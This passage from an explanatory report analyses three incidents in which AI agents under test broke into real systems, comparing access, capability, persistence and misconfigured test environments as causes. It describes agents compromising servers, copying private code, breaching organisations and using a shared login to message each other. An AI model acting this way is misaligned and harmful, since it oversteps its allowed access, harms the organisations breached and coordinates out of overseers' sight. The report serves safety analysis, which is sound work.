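| Scale | About 700 agents out of tens of thousands | 6 runs in 141,006 | 10 runs in 122 |
| First to detect it | Hugging Face | Anthropic, about three months after the earliest breach | AISI, within about three days |
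| Known harm | Servers compromised and private code copied | Three organisations breached | None |

Access seems to matter most in the second and third cases. An agent that breaks into every machine it can reach earns a high score in a sealed test, but the same behaviour is an attack if one of the machines belongs to a real company. The models' earlier results may therefore have included many such break-ins, recorded as successes because every target was fictional.

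Greater ability explains more of the OpenAI case than the Anthropic one. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown security flaws, while Anthropic's models needed much less skill because they got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. Size alone does not explain the OpenAI attack, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model that led it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Persistence probably mattered more than size, since agents were more likely to join the message board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

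Incidents would also become more common as testing expanded, even if the models stayed the same. At Anthropic's overall rate, a developer that ran 1,000 tests would have about a 4% chance of any breach, while one that ran 141,006 would expect six. Anthropic found its breaches because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to look, so part of the July cluster reflects when people searched.

Misconfigured tests contributed to two of the three cases. Anthropic's connection should have been closed, and OpenAI's agents shared a login that let them leave messages for one another. These are ordinary engineering mistakes that more careful checks of the test environments might have caught.

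Investigators would need to trace the behaviour back through a model's development to separate these explanations from the effect of training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

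### Better average behaviour with greater risk

Developers themselves say a model can behave better on average and still be more dangerous. Anthropic said so of Claude Mythos Preview, its best-aligned model at the time. OpenAI makes the related point, in its account of long-running models, that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

Suppose an older model takes an unwanted action once in every 1,000 steps and gives up on a hard task after 20 steps. A newer model takes one only once in every 5,000 steps but keeps going for 500. The newer model is five times less likely to take an unwanted action at each step, yet its chance of taking at least one during a task is nearly 10%, compared with 2% for the older model. A test that stopped both models after 20 steps would show only the improvement. The extra risk in this example comes entirely from the newer model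 working for longer, not from exchanging small failures for large ones.

A model's record in public use may also be weak evidence of how it behaves without the usual safeguards. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI measured how often its models compromised systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, such compromises could be more than 100 times rarer when the models ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. The product would be safer, but its record would be a poor guide to how safely OpenAI could run the same model in its own laboratory.

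A check that measures what a model is able to do can give a warning before any failure occurs. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's rules on dangerous abilities. OpenAI said this had made its work on monitoring and containment more urgent.

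But ExploitGym was also a test of ability, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show its models' full ability. To measure a dangerous ability, testers have to let a model use it, so the test becomes riskier as models improve. Anthropic now says test environments increasingly need the same standard of security as any other system its models run in.
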